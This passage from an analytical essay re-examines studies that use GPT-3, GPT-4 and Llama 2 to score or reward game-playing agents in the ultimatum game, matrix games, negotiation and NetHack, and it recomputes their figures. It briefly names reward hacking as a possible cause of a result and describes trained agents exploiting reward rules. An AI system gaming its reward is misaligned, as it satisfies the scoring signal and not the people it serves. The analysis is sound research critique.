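The most similar work is *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), in which Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues also trained a separate responder but used a language model to supply actions rather than judge them. They asked GPT-4 to impersonate either "a human called Jerry" or a Jerry who cares a lot about fairness, and to decide whether to accept each whole-dollar offer out of $10. They collected ten answers per offer and trained a small network to match how often Jerry accepted. The resulting agent can reject the same offer some of the time, whereas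 a fully trained DQN always picks the action with the higher estimated value.

A user of this method chooses a persona and gets whatever threshold GPT-4 associates with it. The "human" responder rejected offers below about 20%, so it was somewhat more lenient than the people who often reject offers below 30%. The fair responder rejected unbalanced splits. Neither persona resembles the user with a 60% threshold, and a description such as "cares a lot about fairness" would be a poor way to ask for that threshold.

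Coletta and colleagues argue that a language-model reward can only produce behaviour that it reflects, while people sometimes act strangely because they have false beliefs about their situation. This limits the use of such rewards for simulating people, but it matters less for a user who wants an agent to follow a threshold, because the reward is meant to reflect that threshold.

Their experiment also included a proposer that learned from the responses, whereas Kwon and colleagues generated offers at random. When the responder was trained only to collect money and accepted everything, the proposer learned to keep nearly all the money. It learned to offer $2 to the "human" responder and about $5 to the fair one. Rejecting an offer costs the responder money in that round but can lead to better offers later, once the proposer has learned the threshold. A proposer like this one might therefore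 offer $6 to a responder with a 60% threshold, since keeping $4 is better than keeping nothing, but neither study tested this.

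## Naming a goal without examples in matrix games

In the ultimatum game, a prompt has to convey the user's threshold through examples or an explanation, because each user sets their own. But a language model's training text probably includes many definitions of an established term like "Pareto-optimal", so the name alone might be enough for such a goal. Kwon and colleagues tested zero-shot prompting, which gives the model no examples, on the four matrix games with four named goals: total welfare, equality, Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality.

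### From the prompt to the agent

The prompt for Chicken lists four options, A to D, one for each pair of actions. In option A, for example, both players choose action 1 and each gets a reward of 2. The prompt doesn't include the game's name. For total welfare, it ends with a question about which options result in the greatest total welfare, followed by "Let's think step by step" and the unfinished sentence "Total welfare is". GPT-3 has to complete that sentence, so it defines the goal before applying it.

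For comparison, the experimenters used a prompt with the same options but no goal. It asks only which options P1 and P2 should select.

The agent gets a reward of 1 for any outcome that GPT-3 names and 0 for the others. It is again a deep Q-network, but this time it receives no observations. It trains for 500 steps, or about 125 per outcome if it tries them equally often.

An incomplete answer from GPT-3 doesn't hurt the agent's performance. But if GPT-3 names one correct outcome and one wrong one, both get a reward of 1, and the agent may learn to choose either.

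### The results

Without a named goal, labelling accuracy averaged 0.19 instead of 0.61, and agent accuracy 0.54 instead of 0.88.

Kwon and colleagues also tested a scrambled version of each game, with the same payoffs attached to different pairs of actions. Naming the goal improved labelling accuracy by 48% with the regular order and 36% with the scrambled order. These must be percentage points, since their mean, 42, is exactly the gap between the average accuracies of 0.61 and 0.19. Those averages therefore cover both orders, while the agent results that the paper breaks down by goal cover only the regular order.

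Agents trained with GPT-3's rewards were 100% accurate for total welfare and equality, and 75% accurate for Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality. The simplest explanation for the 75% is that the agents failed in one game out of four.

### Chicken, outcome by outcome

*Index of Games*, a page of course slides, lists the same payoffs under the name Hawk-Dove. Two gangsters each choose whether to stay home or attack. If both stay home, each earns 2. If only one attacks, the attacker earns 3.

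| Rewards (P1, P2) | Sum | Equal? | Smaller reward | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| (1, 3) | 4 | No | 1 | Yes |
| (3, 1) | 4 | No | 1 | Yes |
| (0, 0) | 0 | Yes | 0 | No |

Three outcomes tie for the highest total welfare, because an attack moves one point from one player to the other. The same three are Pareto-optimal. Going from (2, 2) to (3, 1), for instance, gives P1 another point but takes one from P2. (0, 0) is not Pareto-optimal, because both players would do better in any other outcome. (2, 2) and (0, 0) satisfy equality. Only (2, 2) satisfies Rawlsian fairness, because its smaller reward is 2 and the smaller reward in every other outcome is at most 1.

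So (2, 2) is the one outcome that satisfies all four goals, and always choosing it is enough to pass every test in Chicken.

### The other three games

The paper prints payoffs only for Chicken, so the table below uses textbook payoffs for the other games. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs come from Runestone Academy's *What Makes a Prisoner’s Dilemma?*, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. In Stag Hunt, two hunters who cooperate get 2 each, one who goes after a hare gets 1, and one who goes after the stag alone gets 0. In Battle of the Sexes, if the couple meet at one partner's favorite outing, that partner gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they don't meet, both get 0.

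| Game | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) | (2, 2), (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) |
| Stag Hunt | (2, 2) | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | (3, 3) | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3), (0, 5), (5, 0) |
| Battle of the Sexes | (2, 1), (1, 2) | Both (0, 0) outcomes | (2, 1), (1, 2) | (2, 1), (1, 2) |

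Mutual cooperation satisfies all four goals in every game where it is available, so only in Battle of the Sexes does an agent have to behave differently for different goals. In that game, the couple must go to different places to satisfy equality but must meet to satisfy the other three goals.

The goals differ more if the scorer has to list every correct outcome. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies only equality. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the outcome is Pareto-optimal but fails the other three goals, and it is the only kind of outcome in the table that separates Pareto-optimality from total welfare. The (1, 3) outcome in Chicken separates total welfare from Rawlsian fairness. But these differences need not show up in the behaviour of an agent that picks a single outcome.

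### How an incomplete answer scores

Kwon and colleagues give a reply a labelling score of 0 if it names any wrong outcome. They are less clear about how they score a reply that misses some correct outcomes but names no wrong ones. If such a reply counted as fully correct, a scorer that always named (2, 2) in Chicken would also have perfect labelling accuracy.

The accuracy they report for random answers suggests that an incomplete reply actually gets partial credit. Suppose a scorer tosses a coin for each of the four outcomes to decide whether to name it. If k outcomes are correct, it avoids all the wrong ones with probability (1/2)^(4−k), and on average it names half of the correct ones. If its score is the share of correct outcomes it names, the expected score is

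½ × (1/2)^(4−k) = 2^(k−5)

For Rawlsian fairness, the table above has one correct outcome in each of three games and two in Battle of the Sexes. The average is (3 × 0.0625 + 0.125)/4 ≈ 0.078, which is the chance rate Kwon and colleagues report. The formula also gives their other three rates: 0.125 for total welfare, 0.125 for equality and 0.172 for Pareto-optimality. If incomplete answers had received full credit, the Rawlsian rate would have been about 0.094 or higher. These matches are also good evidence that the experiment's payoffs had the same pattern of correct outcomes as the textbook ones.

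### A scorer that ignores the goal

From these counts, we can calculate how well a scorer would do if it ignored the user's goal and always named the conventional outcome: mutual cooperation in the three games that have it, and one of the two outcomes where the players meet in Battle of the Sexes.

| Scorer | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, goal named | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3, no goal | 0.19 | 0.54 |
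| Random answers | 0.125 | 0.45 |
| Always the conventional outcome | 0.63 | 0.94 |

The last two rows are calculations, except for the 0.125, which is the average of the published chance rates. The conventional scorer fails to produce a correct agent in only one of the 16 combinations of game and goal, equality in Battle of the Sexes. It beats GPT-3's average on both measures, although it receives no information about what the user wants. An average of 0.88 alone therefore doesn't show that GPT-3 followed the stated goals.

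Agents trained for equality were right in every game, while those trained for Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality were not. If GPT-3 had defaulted to conventional outcomes, its agents would have been perfect for the latter two goals and failed one game for equality. Assuming Battle of the Sexes has the textbook payoffs, the agents trained for equality must have learned to make the couple miss each other.

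This is the best evidence in the matrix games that the rewards followed the stated goal against convention. But it has a serious weakness, because Kwon and colleagues tuned the prompt on Battle of the Sexes, adjusting the wording until it gave accurate results. They then kept the prompt's structure for the other games. So the only combination that could show whether the model was scoring by convention came from the game where they had already selected for correct answers. It would have been better to tune the prompt on Stag Hunt, where one outcome satisfies every goal, and keep Battle of the Sexes for the test.

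### What GPT-3 did without a goal

Asking the model what the players should do, without mentioning a goal, would test more directly for a default. A model that leaned toward cooperation would presumably choose (2, 2) in Chicken, and its answers would score about 0.63 against the four goals.

GPT-3's answers scored 0.19, much closer to the 0.125 expected from random answers. Kwon and colleagues report that GPT-3 often made up payoffs not in the prompt and that its reasoning was incoherent. The agents trained on these answers reached 0.54, but an agent that picks outcomes at random would reach 0.45, because many outcomes satisfy at least one goal. So GPT-3 shows no sign of defaulting to cooperation.

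GPT-3's lack of a default doesn't show that it is neutral between goals, because a model that can't keep track of the payoffs can't express a consistent preference for fairness, even if its training data is full of approval for it. It is therefore also weak evidence about more capable models. Those newer models are not uniformly cooperative. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that 15 frontier models chose the socially beneficial action in only 62% of high-stakes scenarios.

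The comparison also overstates the benefit of naming the goal. In the prompts Kwon and colleagues print, the version without a goal also lacks "Let's think step by step" and the unfinished definition. Some of the 48-point gain may come from getting GPT-3 to reason before it answers. A fairer baseline would have kept the instruction to reason and removed only the name of the goal.

### The wrong definition of Rawlsian fairness

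The unfinished sentences show how GPT-3 defined each goal. It defined total welfare, equality and Pareto-optimality correctly. It defined Rawlsian fairness as the "maxmin value of the game", meaning the minimum reward a player could get if the other player maximized their own reward. Kwon and colleagues call this definition partially correct.

GPT-3 seems to have mixed up two ideas with similar names. Rawlsian fairness is a standard for judging a result on behalf of both players. In game theory, a player's maxmin value is the largest reward that player can guarantee no matter what the opponent does, so it measures one player's safety rather than fairness.

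The two give different answers in Chicken. P1's worst possible reward is 1 if it stays home and 0 if it attacks, so its maxmin value is 1. The outcome where P1 gets 1 is (1, 3), which has a smaller minimum reward than (2, 2). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting but could get 0 by cooperating, so maxmin reasoning leads to mutual defection rather than (3, 3).

If GPT-3 had applied this definition consistently, it would probably have failed in more than one game. The agents trained for Rawlsian fairness were still 75% accurate, so GPT-3 presumably didn't always use its own definition when it judged the options. GPT-3 defined Pareto-optimality correctly, but the agents trained for it were also 75% accurate, so a correct definition didn't guarantee correct judgments.

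By reading the model's definition before training, a user would catch the mistake about Rawlsian fairness and could replace it with a correct definition. The model could still make errors when applying a correct definition to particular outcomes. The user can find those errors by checking every verdict by hand in a game with four outcomes, but that is impossible in a negotiation with thousands of possible dialogues.

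### What happens when the payoffs move

The regular and scrambled versions of Chicken contain the same four pairs of rewards:

| Option | Actions (P1, P2) | Regular rewards | Scrambled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| B | 1, 2 | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| C | 2, 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| D | 2, 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

After scrambling, P1 does better with action 1 whatever P2 does, so the game is no longer really Chicken. But all four goals depend only on the rewards in each outcome, so (2, 2) still satisfies every goal and only its letter has changed. A scorer that worked from the rewards in the prompt would be just as accurate as before.

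GPT-3 was less accurate for most goals. If the version without a goal scored about 0.19 in both orders, accuracy with a named goal fell from roughly 0.67 to 0.55. With only 16 combinations of game and goal, this drop is equivalent to about two fully correct answers becoming wrong.

Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's training data included these games, where each pair of actions usually has particular payoffs. Omitting the name "Chicken" doesn't prevent GPT-3 from giving a memorised answer, because the payoffs alone can be enough to identify a famous game. An answer memorised from the regular version may then be wrong in the scrambled one.

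A preference for option A would produce a similar drop. In the usual layout of Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation comes first, so a scorer that always answered "A" would look both cooperative and accurate. In scrambled Chicken, the same answer selects (3, 1), which fails equality and Rawlsian fairness. The reported averages can't distinguish memory of the games from a preference for A. A further test could keep each pair of actions attached to its usual rewards and change only the order in which the prompt lists the options. Accuracy should then fall if the scorer prefers A, but not if it relies on memory.

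Either explanation is a problem for anyone using the method on a new game, which has no familiar answer. The scrambled results are probably a better guide to accuracy on new games, although even the scrambled games use small whole numbers and familiar kinds of payoffs.

### The goals nobody tested

All four goals treat the two players alike. None asks the agent to favor one player or to harm the other, even though plenty of people play games that way. Two simple additions would have made the test much more demanding:

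- A selfish goal: P1's reward is as large as possible. The right outcome is (3, 1) in Chicken and (5, 0) in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- A spiteful goal: P2's reward is as small as possible. The right outcome is (0, 0) in Chicken, where P1 has to give up everything to hurt P2.

A scorer that always named mutual cooperation would be wrong in all three of these cases. It would be right about the selfish goal in Stag Hunt, though, because hunting the stag together also gives P1 the largest reward. These goals are as easy to state as total welfare and easier to check, so it would be hard to blame a low score on an unfamiliar term such as "Rawlsian".

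Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, study whether GPT models can act on prompts for altruism, cooperation, competitiveness and selfishness in economic games. This covers the missing kind of goal, selfishness, but the models play the games themselves rather than reward another agent's play. A model could follow a selfish instruction well and still give selfish outcomes low scores when rewarding another agent.

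A current model would presumably make few mistakes adding four pairs of small numbers, so repeating the original 16 combinations would reveal little. Testing selfish and spiteful goals would still be informative, because a capable model's wrong answers on them would probably not be arithmetic mistakes.

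## Training stubborn, push-over, competitive and versatile negotiators

In the matrix games, an agent that always cooperated could have passed almost every test without any information about the user's goal. No single strategy could do the same in DealOrNoDeal, because no negotiation can satisfy both the competitive and the push-over rule, or both the stubborn and the versatile rule. The four agents that Kwon and colleagues trained with rewards from GPT-3 had an average accuracy of 0.80, while four agents that all played alike could not have averaged more than 0.50.

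### How Alice learned to negotiate

The coded moves and most of the training procedure come from an earlier project. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) had used them in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* to train agents that tried to score points. Training for a style works like this:

1. A parser turns the human dialogues into coded moves. A message such as "I'd like all the balls" becomes a proposal that lists the items the speaker wants.
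2. Each dialogue provides two training examples, one from each player's side. A neural network learns to predict the next move from that player's item values and the moves so far.
3. One copy of the network becomes Alice and another becomes Bob. Bob's copy never changes again.
4. Alice and Bob negotiate over a new set of items, and chance decides who goes first.
5. GPT-3 reads the negotiation and answers yes or no, and REINFORCE adjusts Alice's network.

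Alice went through the 250 sets of items once. If she negotiated once over each set, she learned her style from about 250 yes-or-no verdicts. By comparison, Lewis and colleagues used 4,086 simulated conversations to teach an agent to collect points. Such short training is more plausible because Alice first learned to imitate people, so some of her early negotiations will show the style by chance and earn a reward.

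Bob's fixed behaviour also affects what Alice learns. In the 2021 experiments, Kwon and colleagues found that agents trained for points against a fixed imitator became aggressive and badgered their partners with the same unfair proposals. The researchers think this happened because Bob's training data contained little of this behaviour, and he couldn't respond in a way that discouraged it.

In one printed negotiation, Alice and her partner bargain over a book, three hats and a ball. Alice repeatedly asks for every item, her partner keeps asking for the book and some of the hats, and they reach no deal. This Alice satisfies the rule for a stubborn negotiator, although her reward was only her points.

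### Three examples for each style

For each style, the prompt contained three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation. To get the negotiations, the experimenters trained an agent for points and had it negotiate with Bob. They made sure each style had at least one example labeled "yes" and one labeled "no".

The paper prints the prompt for the stubborn style. Its examples are:

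- Alice asks for one book, the hat and four balls. Bob asks for the hat, Alice repeats her request, and Bob agrees. She gets 9 points and he gets 0. The label is "Yes", because she repeatedly suggested the same proposal.
- Alice makes the same request once and Bob agrees immediately. She gets 9 points and he gets 4. The label is "No", because she did not repeat a proposal.
- Alice makes three different requests before Bob agrees. She gets 7 points and he gets 10. The label is "No", for the same reason.

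GPT-3 then judges a new negotiation in which Bob asks for all three balls and Alice accepts. Alice, who gets 1 point to Bob's 9, is clearly not stubborn.

The first example suggests that a single repeat is enough to count as "repeatedly". Alice also wins by the most in this example, so without the explanations GPT-3 could have labeled negotiators as stubborn for winning by a lot.

Kwon and colleagues stress that they gave GPT-3 only examples and no definitions of the styles. But the explanation in the first example is almost word for word the rule for the stubborn style. GPT-3 therefore mostly had to apply a rule already in the prompt, as with the "$0.22 < $3" explanation in the ultimatum game.

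To apply it, GPT-3 still had to compare moves across several lines of text. The printed prompt is inconsistent, since the third example calls the items "item0", "item1" and "item2" instead of books, hats and balls. Kwon and colleagues also note that language models tend to give too much weight to the end of a long prompt, and the only "Yes" in this one came first.

### How accurate were the labels and the agents?

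These are the averages over the four styles and three random seeds:

| Source of reward | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Supervised network | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The style rule itself | – | 0.84 |

The supervised network trained on the same three examples GPT-3 was given. It learned to label all three correctly, but did no better than chance on new negotiations. Kwon and colleagues found that it needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3. In the ultimatum game, ten examples were enough because the network only had to find one threshold.

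This comparison favors GPT-3 in two ways. The network didn't get the explanations, which contained most of the information, and it apparently didn't get the final scores either. It received the players' item values and the final division, so it would have had to learn to calculate the scores to determine who was ahead. GPT-3's prompt included both scores, so for the competitive and push-over styles it only had to compare two numbers.

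A more useful baseline is an agent with no particular style. If one repeat counts as stubborn, this agent's accuracies on the stubborn and versatile rules add up to 1. Its accuracies on the competitive and push-over rules add up to the share of negotiations that end in a deal without a tie.

In Lewis and colleagues' experiments, two imitators negotiating with each other reached a deal 88% of the time. In Kwon and colleagues' 2021 experiments, about 8% of an imitator's negotiations ended with equal scores. That leaves about 80% ending in a deal with unequal scores, so an agent that only imitated people would average roughly (1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.45 over the four rules.

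The agents trained on GPT-3's rewards were far above that, so those rewards taught the requested styles. The agents trained on the supervised network's rewards were below it, which suggests that bad rewards trained some of them away from the requested style.

### Why accurate labels can teach nothing

GPT-3 labelled negotiations more accurately than the supervised network for every style except versatile. The supervised network did about as well there because it answered "No" 96% of the time, and "No" was the correct label for about 70% of Alice's training negotiations.

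But these labels were almost useless for training. A scorer that outputs "Yes" 4% of the time gives only about ten rewards over 250 negotiations, and some of those may be for the wrong negotiations. The agents trained on these labels were much less versatile than those trained with GPT-3, even though the two sets of labels were about equally accurate.

If GPT-3 was also right about 70% of the time on versatile, its accuracy on the other three styles must have averaged about 97% to give 90% overall. This is consistent with the paper, which reports 97% for stubborn and calls the labels for stubborn and competitive near-perfect.

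It's odd that GPT-3 did so much worse on versatile than on stubborn, because both rules depend on nearly the same question, with the answers reversed. The explanations may be responsible. In the versatile example that Kwon and colleagues use to illustrate the method, the explanation for the "Yes" label is that Alice suggested different proposals. If Alice asked for the hat, then the book, then the hat again, she would fail the versatile rule for repeating a proposal, even though she had also suggested different ones. An explanation that she never made the same proposal twice would have matched the rule better.

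The comparison with GPT-2 also shows that average labelling accuracy can be a poor guide to agent accuracy. GPT-2's labelling accuracy was 24% above the supervised network's, but its agent accuracy was 2.7% below. These figures are consistent with GPT-2's gaps of 15% and 49% to GPT-3 only if they are all percentage points, which puts GPT-2 at about 0.75 for labels, well above chance, and 0.31 for agents.

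The paper doesn't explain why. GPT-2 may have given the same answer to nearly every negotiation, as the supervised network did for versatile.

### What the trained agents did

Agent accuracy records only whether a negotiation passed the style rule. Kwon and colleagues also measured three features of how the GPT-3-trained agents played: point lead (Alice's points minus Bob's), diversity (the share of Alice's moves that are unique within a negotiation), and agreement (the share of negotiations that end in a deal).

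The last two rows come from Lewis and colleagues, whose agents also faced a fixed imitator but negotiated in English. The comparison is only rough because the training also differed.

| Agent | Point lead | Diversity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Push-over | −2.95 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Competitive | 2.92 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Stubborn | 1.36 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| No style, imitation only | −0.1 | – | 0.88 |
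| No style, trained for points | 2.9 | – | 0.90 |

The push-over agent clearly learned its style. It finished almost 3 points behind Bob, while an imitator finishes about level with Bob and an agent trained for points finishes well ahead. The push-over agent also reached a deal every time, which it had to do to earn the full reward because a failed negotiation doesn't count as losing.

The competitive agent finished almost 3 points ahead, so it learned its style too. But its lead and agreement rate were nearly the same as those of the agent Lewis and colleagues trained for points. A user who wanted a competitive negotiator could probably have skipped GPT-3 and rewarded Alice for her score.

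Its lead might also disappear against people. The points-trained agent of Lewis and colleagues beat the imitator 7.1 points to 4.2, but it lost to people 5.0 to 4.3, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell to 67%. Kwon and colleagues didn't have people negotiate with their style-trained agents, so an agent that is competitive against Bob could be a push-over against a person.

The versatile agent had high diversity because it hardly ever repeated a move, although about 70% of Alice's training negotiations had broken the versatile rule. Its point lead was close to zero, which makes sense because the rule ignores points. Very short negotiations can also have high diversity, and an Alice who accepted Bob's first offer would score 1.0. The paper doesn't give the average number of moves, so quick agreement may explain some of the high diversity.

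The stubborn agent had the lowest diversity, at 0.52. A single repeat in a short negotiation would produce about the same score. For example, if Alice makes a proposal, repeats it once and Bob then agrees, half of her moves are repeats.

Alice can repeat a proposal only if Bob has turned it down. A reward for repetition therefore encourages her to open with demands he won't accept, which may be why the stubborn agent reached the fewest deals. Its results also varied a lot, with a spread of 2.24 around the average lead of 1.36 and about 12 percentage points around the agreement rate.

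Stubbornness is the hardest style to attribute to GPT-3's reward, because agents trained for points already tend to badger their partners. The table would have to include the diversity of a points-trained agent in the same environment to show how much the stubborn reward added. Kwon and colleagues trained such an agent to generate their examples, but they don't report its figures.

### How the true reward can do worse

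Competitive agents trained directly on the style rule could do worse than those trained with GPT-3. Kwon and colleagues explain that the rule-trained agents ended more negotiations in disagreement, which fails the rule. The GPT-3-trained agent reached a deal in 88% of its negotiations, so its accuracy on the competitive rule was at most about 88%.

The competitive rule gives Alice little reason to avoid a breakdown. Her reward is 0 whether she accepts a deal that leaves her one point behind or refuses it and the negotiation fails. When she is likely to lose, she may as well hold out for more. A reward for points would give her a reason to accept, because a deal worth 4 points to her is better than nothing even if Bob gets 5.

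GPT-3's labels had the same problem, since they were nearly identical to the rule's. So there is no reason to think GPT-3 understood competitiveness better than the rule did. With only three random seeds, the difference could easily be chance. Kwon and colleagues give randomness in training and reward hacking as possible explanations.

### Four negotiations over the same items

Kwon and colleagues print four negotiations over a book, a hat and three balls. Alice and Bob both value the hat at 7 points, but only Bob wants the book (3 points) and only Alice wants the balls (1 point each).

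| Style | Alice's first request | Bob's reply | What happens next | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Book and hat | Hat | Alice asks for the book and two balls, and Bob agrees | 2 | 7 |
| Push-over | Book and three balls | Book and hat | Alice agrees | 3 | 10 |
| Competitive | Book and three balls | Book and hat | Alice insists on the hat and three balls, and Bob agrees | 10 | 3 |
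| Stubborn | Hat and one ball | Hat | Alice repeats her request four times, then asks for the hat alone, and Bob disagrees | 0 | 0 |

The push-over and competitive negotiations are identical until Alice's second move. The push-over Alice then accepts Bob's request, while the competitive Alice demands the hat, which she hadn't asked for before, and Bob gives up 7 points without arguing. Few people would do that, so this looks more like a weakness in Bob than skill in Alice.

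The push-over Alice makes her main concession in her opening request, by not asking for the hat. She later gives up a book, but it has no value to her, so the final deal is worth the same 3 points to her as her first request.

The versatile Alice does worse than the push-over. When Bob asks for the hat, she drops it and asks for the book and two balls, which leaves her with 2 points. If she had given Bob the book in exchange for the third ball, she would have had 3 points and he would have had 10. Her new proposal was different, as the style requires, but it gave both of them fewer points than that trade would have. Her reward was based on GPT-3's verdict instead of her points, so she had no incentive to look for a better deal.

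The stubborn Alice concedes only a ball worth 1 point, on her sixth request. This doesn't help, because Bob still wants the hat. He has made the same request five times, so he would also pass the stubborn rule. Both players would have done better if either had given up the hat, because Alice could still have had three balls without it, and Bob could still have had the book.

### Rewording the stubborn prompt

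Real users won't all describe a style in the same way. To see how much the wording mattered, Kwon and colleagues changed one part of the stubborn prompt at a time:

- They replaced "stubborn" with "headstrong", "obstinate" or the rare word "froward".
- They used new example negotiations, with a mix of labels, only "Yes" labels or only "No" labels.
- They wrote two other sets of explanations that a user might plausibly give, one of good quality and one of low quality, and also tried a prompt with no explanations.

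Each figure for a changed prompt is an average over its three versions:

| Prompt | Labelling accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 |
| Different word for the style | 0.91 |
| Different example negotiations | 0.93 |
| Different or missing explanations | 0.79 |
| Supervised network, for comparison | 0.58 |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 is fairly robust to changes in the prompt and that the quality of the explanations matters most. The scores behind the average of 0.79 probably differ widely. If the good explanations did as well as the original ones, the other two versions must have averaged about 0.70.

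Changing the keyword had little effect. The three synonyms averaged 0.91, even though one of them was "froward", a word most people couldn't define. GPT-3 was probably getting the style mainly from the explanations, and relying little on what it had already learned about stubbornness. This is useful for someone whose idea of a style is unusual, because a clear explanation can override the usual meaning of the word.

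This gives less support to the original argument for using a language model, which was that the model has already learned what people mean by words like "stubborn". The paper doesn't test that directly for negotiation, which would require giving GPT-3 the word "stubborn" with no examples or explanations, as the matrix-game prompts did with "Pareto-optimal".

These figures also cover only labelling, so it isn't known how well an agent would learn from the weaker prompts. The 18-percentage-point drop, from 0.97 to 0.79, is larger than the average gap between GPT-3 and GPT-2, which came with a collapse in agent accuracy. A user who writes poor explanations could therefore end up with an agent that doesn't have the style at all.

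### Letting users judge the result

All the results so far depend on the experimenters' own style rules. In a pilot study, Kwon and colleagues asked ten people, who never saw those rules, to choose a style and judge the trained agent themselves. Four chose accommodating styles such as polite or push-over, four chose tougher ones such as stubborn or ambitious, and two chose versatile.

Each participant looked at ten negotiations by an agent trained to score points and picked three as examples. One had to show the style, one had to lack it, and the third could be either. The participant labelled each example and wrote a short explanation, and these went into GPT-3's prompt. The experimenters then trained one agent with this prompt and another with the "Yes" and "No" labels swapped. Each agent played ten test negotiations, and the participant rated from 1 to 5 how well the agent matched the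 chosen style.

The agents trained with the correct labels averaged 3.72 and the ones with swapped labels averaged 1.56, a significant difference (p < 0.001). So GPT-3's rewards could move an agent toward the style the user wanted, even when no exact rule defined that style.

However, the comparison agent was trained to do the opposite of what the user asked, so the gap of 2.16 points doesn't show how much the correct labels helped on their own. If an agent with no style would have averaged 3.5, nearly the whole gap came from making the comparison agent worse, but if it would have averaged 2, most of the gap came from the correct labels. The agent that produced the ten example negotiations was a suitable baseline, and the experimenters could have asked participants to rate it too.

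With the labels swapped, and if the rest of the prompt stayed the same, a participant who chose "polite" got a second agent whose prompt labelled polite behaviour as not polite. GPT-3 apparently followed these labels so closely that participants rated the resulting agents very low. This supports the finding from the reworded prompts that a user's own labels and explanations can outweigh a word's ordinary meaning.

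The paper gives only overall averages, so the tougher styles may have turned out better or worse than the accommodating ones. With four people in each group, even separate averages would have been imprecise.

The ratings also can't confirm that the style rules match what people mean by each style. In 2021, Kwon and colleagues had 101 people negotiate with several agents and asked whether each one was a push-over. The agent with the highest push-over ratings had trained with a partner that kept learning from an expert. It scored more points against people than a second agent, which had alternated between imitating people and training for points. If people judged push-overs by the final score, as the style rule does, they should have rated the second agent as more of a push-over.

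## Getting a play style into agents for longer games

Kwon and colleagues were able to have GPT-3 judge whole negotiations because none lasted more than 100 steps. Winning the dungeon-exploration computer game NetHack takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps. A language model needs a lot of compute to process a transcript that long, and a single judgment at the end gives almost no information about which steps led to it. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Lewis and colleagues used, a move 100 steps before the end gets 0.6% of the final move's credit, and one 1,000 steps before the end gets almost none.

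Researchers working on longer games have therefore used language models in other ways, such as to compare single events, recommend actions, set the weights in a hand-written reward, or choose among styles the agent has already learned.

### Comparing pairs of events

NetHack players explore randomly generated levels, fight monsters and collect gold. On about 10–20% of screens the game displays a short message, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens." Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, turned these messages into a reward in three stages:

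1. They collected messages from an existing agent as it learned to maximise the game score. They then drew 500,000 pairs and had Llama 2, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, pick the better message in each pair or neither.
2. A small network, called a reward model, learned to give every message a number that fitted those choices.
3. A new agent trained on these numbers, either alone or combined with the game's own reward.

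Llama 2 works only in the first stage, so its cost doesn't grow with the number of steps the agent plays.

If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for two messages, the reward model's probability that A is the better one is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The loss for the pair is −log P(A over B) if Llama 2 picked A, −log P(B over A) if it picked B, and the average of the two if it picked neither. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 0, then P(A over B) is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13 if Llama 2 picked A and 2.13 if it picked B. In the second case, training moves r(A) and r(B) closer together or reverses their order.

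The agent doesn't receive r directly. Its reward for a message m is

r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) is at or above the median, and 0 otherwise

where N(m) counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode. The second appearance earns an eighth of the first and the third earns a twenty-seventh. Without this division, agents got stuck in loops, chasing armor and weapons that they had no way to use.

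The formula limits which styles the method can teach. Repeats of a message add only about 20% to the first reward in total, however many there are, so a repetitive style, like the stubborn negotiator's, would earn very little. The cut-off at the median also gives a reward of 0 to both acts the user dislikes and acts the user doesn't care about. And because Llama 2 evaluates each message without its context, it can't recognise a style that depends on the order of events.

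### Gold, stairs and monsters

With a general prompt about playing well, an agent trained on Motif's reward alone achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Klissarov and colleagues then wrote three prompts, each for a particular style. The table compares each resulting agent with one whose prompt contained no style or hints about the game. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five training runs.

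| Agent | Llama 2 should prefer | Llama 2 should never prefer | Change in the preferred behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Collecting gold | Fighting or going down the dungeon | +106% gold (64% to 157%) |
| Descender | Going down the dungeon | Fighting or collecting gold | +17% depth (9% to 26%) |
| Monster Slayer | Fighting | Collecting gold or going down the dungeon | +150% kills (140% to 161%) |

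The gold and combat prompts clearly had an effect. The Descender probably gained less because descending is already ordinary progress in NetHack. Llama 2 lists going down through the levels first when it describes the goal of the game, so even the prompt without a style presumably rewarded descending.

These figures measure only what each user wanted more of, so they don't show whether the agents obeyed instructions containing "never". A Gold Collector that found about twice as much gold while killing everything in its way would still score +106%. This is a real concern because, with the median cut-off, the reward can't penalize a forbidden kill more than a harmless step.

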